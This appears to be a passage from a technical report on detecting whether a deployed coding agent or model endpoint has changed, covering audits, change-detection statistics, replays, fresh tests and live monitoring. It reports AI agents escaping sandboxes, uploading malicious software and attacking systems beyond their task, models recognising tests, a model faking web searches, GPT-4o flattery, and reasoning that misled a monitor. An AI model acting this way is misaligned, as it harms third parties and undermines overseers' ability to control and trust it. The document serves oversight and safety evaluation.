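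Asking a model how confident it is may reveal more than asking for a yes or no. One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same verdict in every run he could score, so the verdict couldn't show whether he had altered the model's computation. But the model was less confident in that verdict when he had, and its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. That is too weak to support a decision about an individual session, but it could help the coding company choose which sessions to read first.

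Asking a model questions while it works can also provide information that a record of its actions lacks. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict when the model was about to switch from a good move to a bad one. A prediction based on its behaviour alone scored 0.273 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and adding its answers to questions about the maze raised the score to 0.334. The improvement was modest, but it came from answers to simple factual questions that the researchers could check. The coding company could similarly have the harness ask, before each write, which repository the file belongs to. The harness should still look up the real answer before allowing the write.

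If the company does rely on such answers, it has to test them again whenever it changes the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tracked one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training. After an early stage, the model claimed to detect an injection about 11 percentage points more often when there was none than when there was one. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it made that claim about 10 points more often when there was an injection than when there was none.

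## Judging whether the system has changed since the record

After all the corrections, the estimate from the coding agent's log is that about 29 of every 10,000 sessions contain a stray write. This estimate is for the configuration that ran from Monday to Thursday. If someone changed the configuration on Friday morning, the estimate could be wrong for today even if it was right for last week.

### What can change under the same name

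| What changes | How it could affect the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Weights | A newly trained version tends to fix shared files directly |
| System prompt | Someone deletes the line that names the assigned repository |
| Tools | The build tool starts saving its output in a shared folder |
| Safeguards | An administrator loosens the rule that blocks writes to other folders |
| Serving software | A fault sends some requests to wrongly configured servers |
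| Users and tasks | A large new customer asks for many more builds |

The change in the last row isn't to the agent, but it can still affect the rate. If the agent kept its earlier rates of 1.1% in sessions that use a build script and 0.1% in the rest, doubling build-script sessions from 1,000 to 2,000 a day would raise the expected count from 20 to 30.

Even a model's weights can change completely while the name in the request stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI announced the change in its public changelog, but a customer's log could have kept recording the old name.

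### How people noticed past changes

A test can show that a system's behaviour has changed without showing that its ability has. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the model's default guess had changed but its mathematical ability probably hadn't. The paper also found that much less of GPT-4's code ran without editing in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around it. This change in behaviour could break a program that ran the code directly, but it didn't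 show that the model had become worse at programming.

The two versions also had different labels, so the study did not uncover a secret change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and gives Grok as an example of unannounced changes. Modified system prompts reached Grok's users on X three times in 2025, and xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

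OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained about the model's flattery. OpenAI's evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, and another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Anthropic investigated because users complained. Its evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

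Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in 2026, tracing complaints about its coding agent to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. On 26 March, it tried to reduce computation by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it was doing things. On 16 April, the company told the agent to keep its text short, which made its code worse. Anyone who used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and the default settings had seven configurations in under two months.

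| Dates in 2026 | Default reasoning | Bug clearing old reasoning | Instruction to write less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 3 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

Anthropic started looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it could hardly tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Several weeks of testing the instruction to write less had also shown no decline. Anthropic found one only when it removed lines of the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

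Claude Code changed six times without affecting the interface through which other companies use Claude's models, so someone monitoring only that interface would have seen no change. A company that wants to know whether its agent has changed therefore has to monitor the whole agent, including the harness and its settings.

### Why a test of an early version may not describe the released one

Developers and outside testers often examine a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved during training, weeks before the release. Further training can change the model in ways nobody intended. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gave Llama-3 8B a small amount of extra training on computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, a statistical test detected the difference between the old and new outputs more than half the time. Training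 on one subject can therefore affect answers on another, so a developer can't assume that a behaviour stayed the same because the last weeks of training were about something else. A detectable difference in wording doesn't mean, however, that the model has become more or less safe.

The rest of the configuration may differ too. Pan, Hong and Xie note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that agents have affected real systems during cybersecurity tests whose organisers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards. Break-ins may be much more frequent in such a test than in the released product. Other behaviours may be less frequent in the test, because the product has tools, long sessions or demanding customers that the test lacked.

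An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the Claude break-in of January 2026, before Anthropic released the model in February. The transcript is strong evidence of what that version did under those conditions, but Anthropic would have to rerun the test on the released version to find out whether it would do the same. Pan and colleagues advise companies to document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it could affect, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. They offer this as engineering advice and don't measure how often old evidence turns out to be wrong.

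### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

If another firm runs the model, the coding company may not be able to look up which weights that firm loaded. It can instead send the same prompts many times and check whether each answer appears about as often as it did in answers collected earlier or from the model's official interface. A single answer is little use because model output is usually partly random.

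Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as a set of letters, numbers or colours. Models tend to have favourites. Suppose the coding company's model chose 7 in 700 of 1,000 earlier answers but only 25 of 50 new ones. The test pools both samples to work out how many sevens to expect if nothing had changed, which is about 34.5 among the new answers. It then compares the actual and expected counts for every answer in both samples:

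χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)²/expected count

Here χ² is 8.9, and an unchanged model would produce a value that high only about three times in 1,000 tests. The test combines the results so that one prompt with a clear difference can outweigh four that show none.

They tested 16 models, comparing each one's answers with those of the 15 others and with new answers of its own. An audit used 50 answers to each prompt, or 250 requests. For the four models they studied in more detail, over 99.5% of the decisions were correct, and an audit cost less than five cents. This average gives little weight to false alarms, because only one comparison in 16 involved an unchanged model. It could still be above 99.5% if the test wrongly flagged unchanged models 7% of the time. (The researchers set it to do so 5% of the time.)

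A model can also fail the test when only its system prompt or settings have changed. Miao and colleagues tested minor, moderate and large changes of this kind. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after a large change, such as a new persona, and some minor changes often caused failures in three of the four models. This sensitivity is a serious weakness for someone accusing a reseller of fraud, but it is mostly an advantage for the coding agent's owner, because a new system prompt can matter as much as a new model.

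To find out whether the model or its prompt has changed, the owner could also test which tools the model picks. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a model several tools that do the same job and record which one it chooses. With 20 such situations and 50 tries at each, their test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. It raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself, though with only 36 comparisons the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. When they added system prompts like those a provider might insert, the test wrongly reported a different model 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two tests based on text or word probabilities. So if the coding company's model gives different answers but still picks the same tools, a new prompt is a more likely explanation than a new model.

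Subtler changes are harder to detect. To save money, a provider may *quantise* a model, storing its weights less precisely. Gao and colleagues looked for this and for watermarks, hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written, by comparing whole passages instead of single choices. They count the positions at which two passages match, then calculate

distance = average match within sample A + average match within sample B − 2 × average match between A and B

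One test for change measures the distance between two samples of text. If both samples come from the same model, passages match about as well between samples as within them, so the distance is close to zero. With ten passages for each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected 77.4% of the changes studied. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantisation.

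A fault that affects only some requests also leaves less evidence in the record. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the fault affected 16% of requests at its peak. At that rate, an audit of 250 requests would include about 40 affected answers. At 1%, it would include two or three.

### What audits of real services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's interface to one model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven produced different outputs from Meta's published weights. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of these. The test could not show whether a provider had quantised the model, swapped it for another or made a mistake, although some endpoints' outputs were further from the original model's than a different model's would have been.

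*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resold access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. The audit tested eight models on each of three popular services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. These results apply only to the three services, and a failed check doesn't prove that the operator intended to deceive anyone.

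Zhang and colleagues also warn that passing an audit in one period does not establish what the endpoint will serve later. Checks are now cheap enough to repeat regularly. One method requests a single word of output and compares the probabilities that some interfaces report for each possible word. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on deliberately altered models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of further training.

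For the many interfaces that don't report these probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. This method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. A provider that recognises the test prompts could evade both methods by sending those prompts to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

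A detected change may also be harmless. In one case from the 2025 study, the words in an endpoint's answers changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text. The owner would still need to check whether a change affects stray writes.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

If the owner doesn't know when changes happened, a simple formula gives the chance that a record is still current. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, each independently of the others. Then the chance that none happens in a period of length a is

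chance of no change = e^(−λa)

If the system changes once every 30 days on average, λ is 1/30 per day. A log whose newest entry is 7 days old then has a 79% chance of describing the current system. At 60 days, the chance is 14%.

The answer depends on λ, and the monitoring studies give a rough estimate of it for model endpoints. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for over four months, though not all for the whole period, and found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation. The 2026 study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The next table also includes the six changes to Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April.

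| System | Average time between changes | Chance of none in 7 days | Chance of none in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30 days | 79% | 14% |
| 189 endpoints, 2025 | 422 days | 98% | 87% |
| 53 endpoints, 2026 | 152 days | 96% | 67% |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | 9 days | 47% | Under 1% |

None of these rates is precise. The 2025 study could not confirm its 37 suspected changes, and it probably missed small ones because it set a high threshold for counting a change. The 2026 study counted a change only if the endpoint had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after it. That leaves about 15 days when a change could count, so the true average may be closer to one every 100 days. The Claude Code figure comes from a period that Anthropic wrote about because things had gone wrong, and other months may have been quieter. But the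 large difference makes sense, because an agent has many more parts that can change than a model endpoint does.

A dated record of changes is a much better guide than the formula. Suppose the owner's log ended seven days ago. The formula gives a 79% chance that it is still current. But if the company's records show that someone edited the system prompt three days ago, the log describes the old configuration. If the records show no change, the owner only has to allow for unrecorded changes. If the company records nine out of ten changes, unrecorded ones happen about once every 300 days, and the chance that the log is still current is 98% after 7 days and 82% after 60.

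The formula also assumes that one change doesn't make another more likely, but changes often come together. For example, Anthropic added its instruction to write less on the day it released Opus 4.7. A change record can show these clusters and what changed, so the owner can judge whether a change could plausibly affect stray writes.

To be useful, the record must include the exact time of each change, the models and share of traffic it affected, and the time of any reversal. Anthropic says its three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Without those details, someone comparing Claude Code transcripts from before and after 26 March would mix sessions the bug affected with sessions that had never been idle for an hour.

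The coding company may not hear about changes a supplier makes. When asked about suspected changes for the 2025 study, two of four providers did not reply. The other two, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, although Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The company should therefore combine its own change record with outside tests of the supplier's model. If either shows a change, the old rate of stray writes is only a starting guess, and the owner needs to test the new configuration.

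### Detecting a change from the case counts

An unrecorded change may still show up in the number of confirmed cases. A doubling from 20 to 40 a day would be obvious, but a rise to 24 would not, because an unchanged agent produces 24 or more cases on about a fifth of days. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up weak evidence over many days.

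The owner first chooses the normal daily average, m₀, and a changed average that would be worth detecting, m₁. If cases occur independently, a day with x cases gets the score

score = x × ln(m₁/m₀) − (m₁ − m₀)

Each day's score is the logarithm of how many times more probable that day's count is at the changed average than at the normal one. For a rise in the average from 20 cases a day to 24, the score is 0.182x − 4, where x is the day's count. A day with 20 cases scores −0.35, and a day with 24 scores +0.38. The owner adds each day's score to a running total but never lets the total fall below zero, because a long quiet period would otherwise make it so negative that the alarm would be delayed.

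The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. A threshold of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, keeps false alarms down to about one every 1,000 days or fewer. If the average rises to 24, the total grows by about 0.376 a day and takes around 18 days to reach 6.9. In general,

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms)/KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average score per day after the change. It measures how easy it is to tell the new rate (m₁) from the old one (m₀) using the data. For counts like these, it equals m₁ × ln(m₁/m₀) − (m₁ − m₀).

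| New daily average (normally 20) | KL divergence per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.73 | 1 day |
| 30 | 2.16 | 3 days |
| 24 | 0.376 | 18 days |
| 22 | 0.097 | 71 days |
| 10 | 3.07 | 2 days |

Even if the owner accepted a false alarm every 100 days instead of every 1,000, detecting a rise to 24 would still take about 12 days. The method is also slow for rare events. If the agent deleted another team's repository once every 100 days on average, a doubling of that rate would take nearly five years to detect.

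These delays don't include the time reviewers take to confirm cases. The company's case counts are complete about two days after the sessions, so the owner would detect a doubling after about three days and a rise to 24 after about 20 days. If the owner used only the cases that reviewers confirm on the same day, normally half the total, they would detect a doubling in about two days but a rise to 24 in about 37 days. The same-day counts are therefore better for detecting large rises, and the complete counts for small ones. However, the same-day counts would miss a rise that also slowed the reviewers down.

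The method can be slow to detect an increase smaller than the one m₁ was chosen for. If the owner sets m₁ to 40 cases a day and the average rises to only 24, the typical daily score is −3.4, so the total keeps falling back to zero and the alarm may not go off for a very long time. Running several versions at once, each with a different m₁, would cover more sizes of change but produce more false alarms.

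The false-alarm rate is accurate only if cases are independent and the normal average is 20. Pan and colleagues point out that records from systems in use can vary more than independent events would, so a cluster of stray writes from one customer may set off the alarm even though the agent has not changed. The owner can reduce this problem by testing the threshold on several months of past counts, or by counting affected customers instead of sessions.

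An alarm means that the number of confirmed cases has probably changed. A change in the agent could cause this, but so could an improvement to the company's filter or more customer requests for builds. The owner would then check whether the agent, the filter or the mix of tasks changed shortly before the total started rising.

### Whether past errors predict later ones

Cases may also cluster because one error leads to another. If a coding agent misreads a failing test and edits the wrong file, the results of that edit can mislead it further. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers inserted wrong steps into a model's context and found that it did worse on later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but the versions that could reason before answering did not.

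A *Hawkes process* is a mathematical model of events that make further events more likely. In a simple version,

error rate now = normal rate + sum over past errors of (boost × e^(−decay × time since that error))

Suppose the normal rate is 0.5 errors an hour, and each error temporarily raises the rate by 1 an hour, an increase that halves every 20 minutes. The rate right after a single error is 1.5 an hour, and 20 minutes later it is 1.0.

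Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict when later ones will occur. They used records of coding agents at work on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and labelled two kinds of error: false beliefs about the project and actions the agent could not or should not take. They fitted one model with past errors and one without, then compared them on 78 sessions not used for fitting, which contained 52 errors. The model with past errors predicted the timing better by 10.0 nats, a unit of logarithmic score, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. This means it gave what happened about 1.2 times as much probability per error.

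They also analysed 9,017 decisions by agents in ODCV-Bench, a set of tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. In 270 of those decisions, the agent failed to carry out a step or broke the required format. Knowing about earlier failures improved the prediction score by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with an interval of 1.9 to 7.0. This is equivalent to assigning about 1.15 times as much probability to each failure, so the benefit was again real but modest.

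The researchers call both analyses exploratory. The error labels in the coding sessions are provisional, and the researchers had tried different versions of the model before settling on the larger test set. Their intervals don't account for either problem. The results also don't establish that errors cause further errors. Some sessions may be harder in ways the models didn't account for, in which case an early error would be a sign of a difficult task. This hardly matters for prediction, but it does matter for deciding what to do. If errors cause more errors, correcting the first one should prevent some of the later ones, but if the task is just hard, the agent may keep making mistakes even after the correction.

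This evidence is about errors within a session or task. The coding agent has no memory between sessions, so a stray write on Thursday can cause errors on Friday only if it left behind something that Friday's session reads, such as a damaged settings file. Within a session, a first stray write would be a reason to check the agent's remaining actions more closely. But sessions last about ten minutes and reviewers need at least three hours to confirm a case, so the company could do this only if software detected the write before the session ended.

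## Testing and watching the system as it runs

Suppose someone edits the coding agent's system prompt early on Friday. Reviewers won't finish Friday's sessions until Sunday, but the owner can get evidence sooner by replaying saved situations on the new configuration, giving it fresh tasks with known correct outcomes, or reviewing real sessions as they run.

| Method | Age of the evidence | What it cannot show |
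|---|---|---|
| Replay | The response is minutes old, but the situation is as old as the log | How often such situations arise now |
| Fresh tasks | Minutes to hours | How the agent handles work unlike the test tasks |
| Live review | Seconds to about an hour | Anything the monitor misses or doesn't cover |

### Replaying a saved situation

To replay a stray write, the owner cuts the transcript just before the write, restores the files to their state at that moment and lets the new configuration continue. Model output is partly random, so the owner repeats this many times and counts the stray writes. The owner can also change one detail of the situation and see whether the count changes.

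Anthropic did this with three of its four break-ins, using nine models. Each rerun lasted one turn and started just before the original model took a harmful step. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 settled on a plan to upload malicious software to PyPI, a public package registry. In another, an internal research model started on machines near its assigned target. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The next table gives approximate results for the model from each incident and for two newer models.

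| Situation | Original model went ahead | Opus 5 went ahead | Mythos 5.1 went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's upload plan | 77% | 0% | 15% |
| Internal model's neighbouring machines | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 25% |
| Opus 4.7's real company | 83% | 52% | 18% |

In 23% of reruns, Mythos 5 did not repeat a step it had taken in the incident. So if the coding agent's owner replays an old stray write and the new configuration repeats it only 77% of the time, the new prompt may have changed nothing. The owner has to replay the write under the old configuration too and compare the rates.

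A good outcome in a log can be just as unrepresentative. The internal research model stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a two-thirds chance of stopping within 200 actions, but if it tended to make the same decision each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

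### How changes to the situation altered the result

In further reruns, Anthropic edited what the models saw.

| Model | Change | Share of reruns that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No reminder of the task's scope | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder three turns earlier | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder immediately before | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | No change | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 67% |
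| Opus 4.7 | Banner forbidding access | 23%, almost all only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already had enough evidence that the company was real, so adding more made little difference. Its behavior depended on whether it had permission. For Mythos 5, signs that the internet was real changed what it wrote more than what it did. When it was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns without these signs and 88% with them. It still acted outside its assigned environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. This experiment lasted five turns and used a different measure, so the 45% isn't comparable with the 77% above. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a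 simulated way to upload it.

A replay that uses the right weights but a bare test harness can produce badly wrong estimates of how the released system behaves. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the models ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products.

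Replays also include the earlier part of the transcript, which can make the model more likely to continue in the same direction. A model that starts at action 67, for example, has 66 actions in its context that it may not have chosen itself. In the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the tool results, which may have differed from what the real systems would have returned.

OpenAI has used replay to test safeguards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after several incidents, including one in which the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post results on GitHub. OpenAI then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the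 ones they missed to be low-severity, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI also warns that a rerun may not repeat the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the model doesn't misbehave in a rerun, that run doesn't show whether the safeguards would have caught the original misbehaviour.

### From one situation to a frequency

A replay measures how often the agent does something in one situation. Its frequency in use also depends on how often each situation comes up:

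rate in use = sum over situations of (share of sessions in that situation × rate in that situation)

Suppose the owner replays a session in which a customer's build file pointed to a shared folder. The system writes to that folder in 60 of 100 replays with the old prompt and in 30 of 100 with the new one. If 20 sessions a day have such a build file, the new prompt prevents about 6 stray writes a day. But the owner can't learn from the replay how many sessions have such a file, or whether the new prompt causes stray writes in the other 9,980. Similarly, Opus 5 never went ahead in one of Anthropic's three situations and nearly always did in another. Averaging the three wouldn't give its rate in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose situations that had gone wrong.

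Replaying a random sample of ordinary sessions avoids this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared these predicted rates with the rates after release.

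Most of the predictions from replay were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall. Replay was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8 of 11. Replay is therefore most useful when behaviour has changed, which is also when the old log is least reliable.

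Replay's worst prediction was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the result with what it had done. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, rather than from changes in what users asked.

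The coding company can use the same check. If it replays a large random sample of last week's sessions on last week's configuration, it should find about 29 cases per 10,000. If it finds only 10, the replays are probably missing something that leads the agent to stray, and the owner shouldn't trust them to predict Friday's rate.

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. An AI judge then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5%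 of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

People outside the company usually can't get its logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public chats as a substitute. Williams and colleagues tested predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and found they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. Those tests used only chat data, so they don't show how well public data would work for coding agents.

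### Fresh tasks and how many to run

For a fresh test, the owner prepares a coding task with a copy of a repository and some neighbouring folders, and confirms that a correct solution changes files only inside the repository. The agent does the task with Friday's prompt, tools and permissions. A program outside the agent's control then compares the neighbouring folders with their earlier state. The comparison takes seconds, so the owner doesn't have to wait two days for a reviewer.

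The tasks have to be solvable, or the owner has to know which ones are not. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, were ones that none of its models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can't finish a task properly may try things it would never need to do on an ordinary one. The owner could include some impossible tasks on purpose, but should report their results separately.

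If the agent still strays in 29 of every 10,000 sessions, 100 fresh sessions have only a 25% chance (1 − 0.9971¹⁰⁰) of including at least one case. A 95% chance requires about 1,030 sessions. Each session takes ten minutes, so the owner can have the result in under two hours by running 100 at a time.

However, 1,030 sessions are only enough to detect the behaviour. If the owner finds one case, the 95% range for the rate runs from less than 1 to about 54 per 10,000 sessions. If the owner finds none, the new prompt may have helped, but a prompt that only halved the rate would give that result 22% of the time.

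| Purpose | Fresh sessions needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one case, with 95% probability | 1,030 |
| Estimate the rate with a standard error of 20% | 8,600 |
| Detect a halving between two configurations, with 80% probability | 16,000 for each |

The last row allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. All three rows assume that the fresh tasks resemble real work and that cases occur independently.

The owner can expect to see a case in fewer test sessions by testing where cases are more likely. Sessions with a build script had a confirmed rate of 1.1%, or about 1.5% after correcting for coverage and sensitivity, so testing about 195 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The owner would then have to test other sessions separately and weight the result for each group by that group's share of the day's work.

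After its incidents, Anthropic also built new scenarios, including a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5 is 75% to 87%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The 82% figure is the rate of severely harmful actions in this new scenario, not the share of replays in which the incident recurred.

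But that range accounts only for chance variation within this scenario. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. Results also varied between scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of the hacking runs. In a set of software and data tasks, it tried to get out of its sandbox in 70% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to.

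### Whether the agent recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A model that suspects someone is checking its honesty may behave better than usual, while a model that thinks nothing around it is real may be more reckless. In every hacking run where Anthropic's models did severe harm, the models had described the situation as fake in some way. They were right, so the 82% may overstate what Mythos 5 would do if it believed it could hurt real people. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation, so a system's owner can't rely on the model to recognize that the system is real.

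Williams and colleagues measured recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test, searched the model's reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested, and searched the same reasoning for thoughts about how someone would grade or oversee the model.

| Transcripts | Copy identified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
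|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The copy also identified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests of ability, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Its answers show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that the model doing the task had noticed the test or changed its behaviour. The reasoning columns give more direct evidence of this, although a model can notice something without writing it down.

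A model can also come to recognize tests more often as training continues. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an OpenAI training run in which signs of this recognition rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. This is another reason to repeat tests on the released version.

Tasks taken from real work reduce this problem. The coding company could use problems its engineers have already solved, keep the customer's original wording and restore the surrounding folders as they were. It could then ask a language model to sort a mixture of transcripts into test and real. If the model is right only about half the time, the tests probably have no obvious giveaway, though the coding agent might still notice something the sorting model missed.

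### Watching live sessions

Live review examines the agent's real work, so there is no artificial task for the agent to recognise. Monitoring software receives each proposed tool call, along with the session so far, and checks whether the task permits the call. It can allow the call, block it, pause the session or alert a person.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe how the companies changed their monitoring after July 2026. Both mention reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts at a task.

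| Company | Before the incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors covered many major training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use, but not the tests behind the break-in | Monitoring is mandatory for reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it covers all use with tools |
| Anthropic | Monitors covered some high-risk tests live, but the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards | A live classifier covers internal cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning. Later review covers most other internal agent use |

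High overall monitoring coverage can still leave some kinds of work unmonitored. OpenAI's earlier monitoring covered most coding sessions, but that did not help catch agents in a cybersecurity test that had no monitor. The coding company should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of work, especially for sessions with unusual permissions or weaker safeguards.

The two companies' systems also work at different speeds. Anthropic's live classifier can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, these targets allow about an hour. A response within that time could make a large difference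 in a break-in that lasts for days, but the coding agent's ten-minute session would be over before anyone looked at the alert.

Neither company gives alert counts in its August post, so outsiders can't calculate how many alerts staff handle or how many are false. Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of its incidents and reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but it gives no percentage. The later-review monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning had misled flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused.

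Tests on past incidents can also make a monitor look better than it is. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face break-in to make its monitors better at finding that kind of behaviour. The monitors' success on the same incident is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on a different one.

### Speed, cost and false alarms

Suppose each coding session makes 60 tool calls, for a total of 600,000 a day across all sessions. Making each call wait two seconds for a monitor would add two minutes to a ten-minute session. The company could let the calls run while the monitor checks them, but some stray writes would then finish before the alert.

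Even a tiny false-alarm rate produces many alerts at this scale. The next table compares two possible settings, assuming each alert takes five minutes to check.

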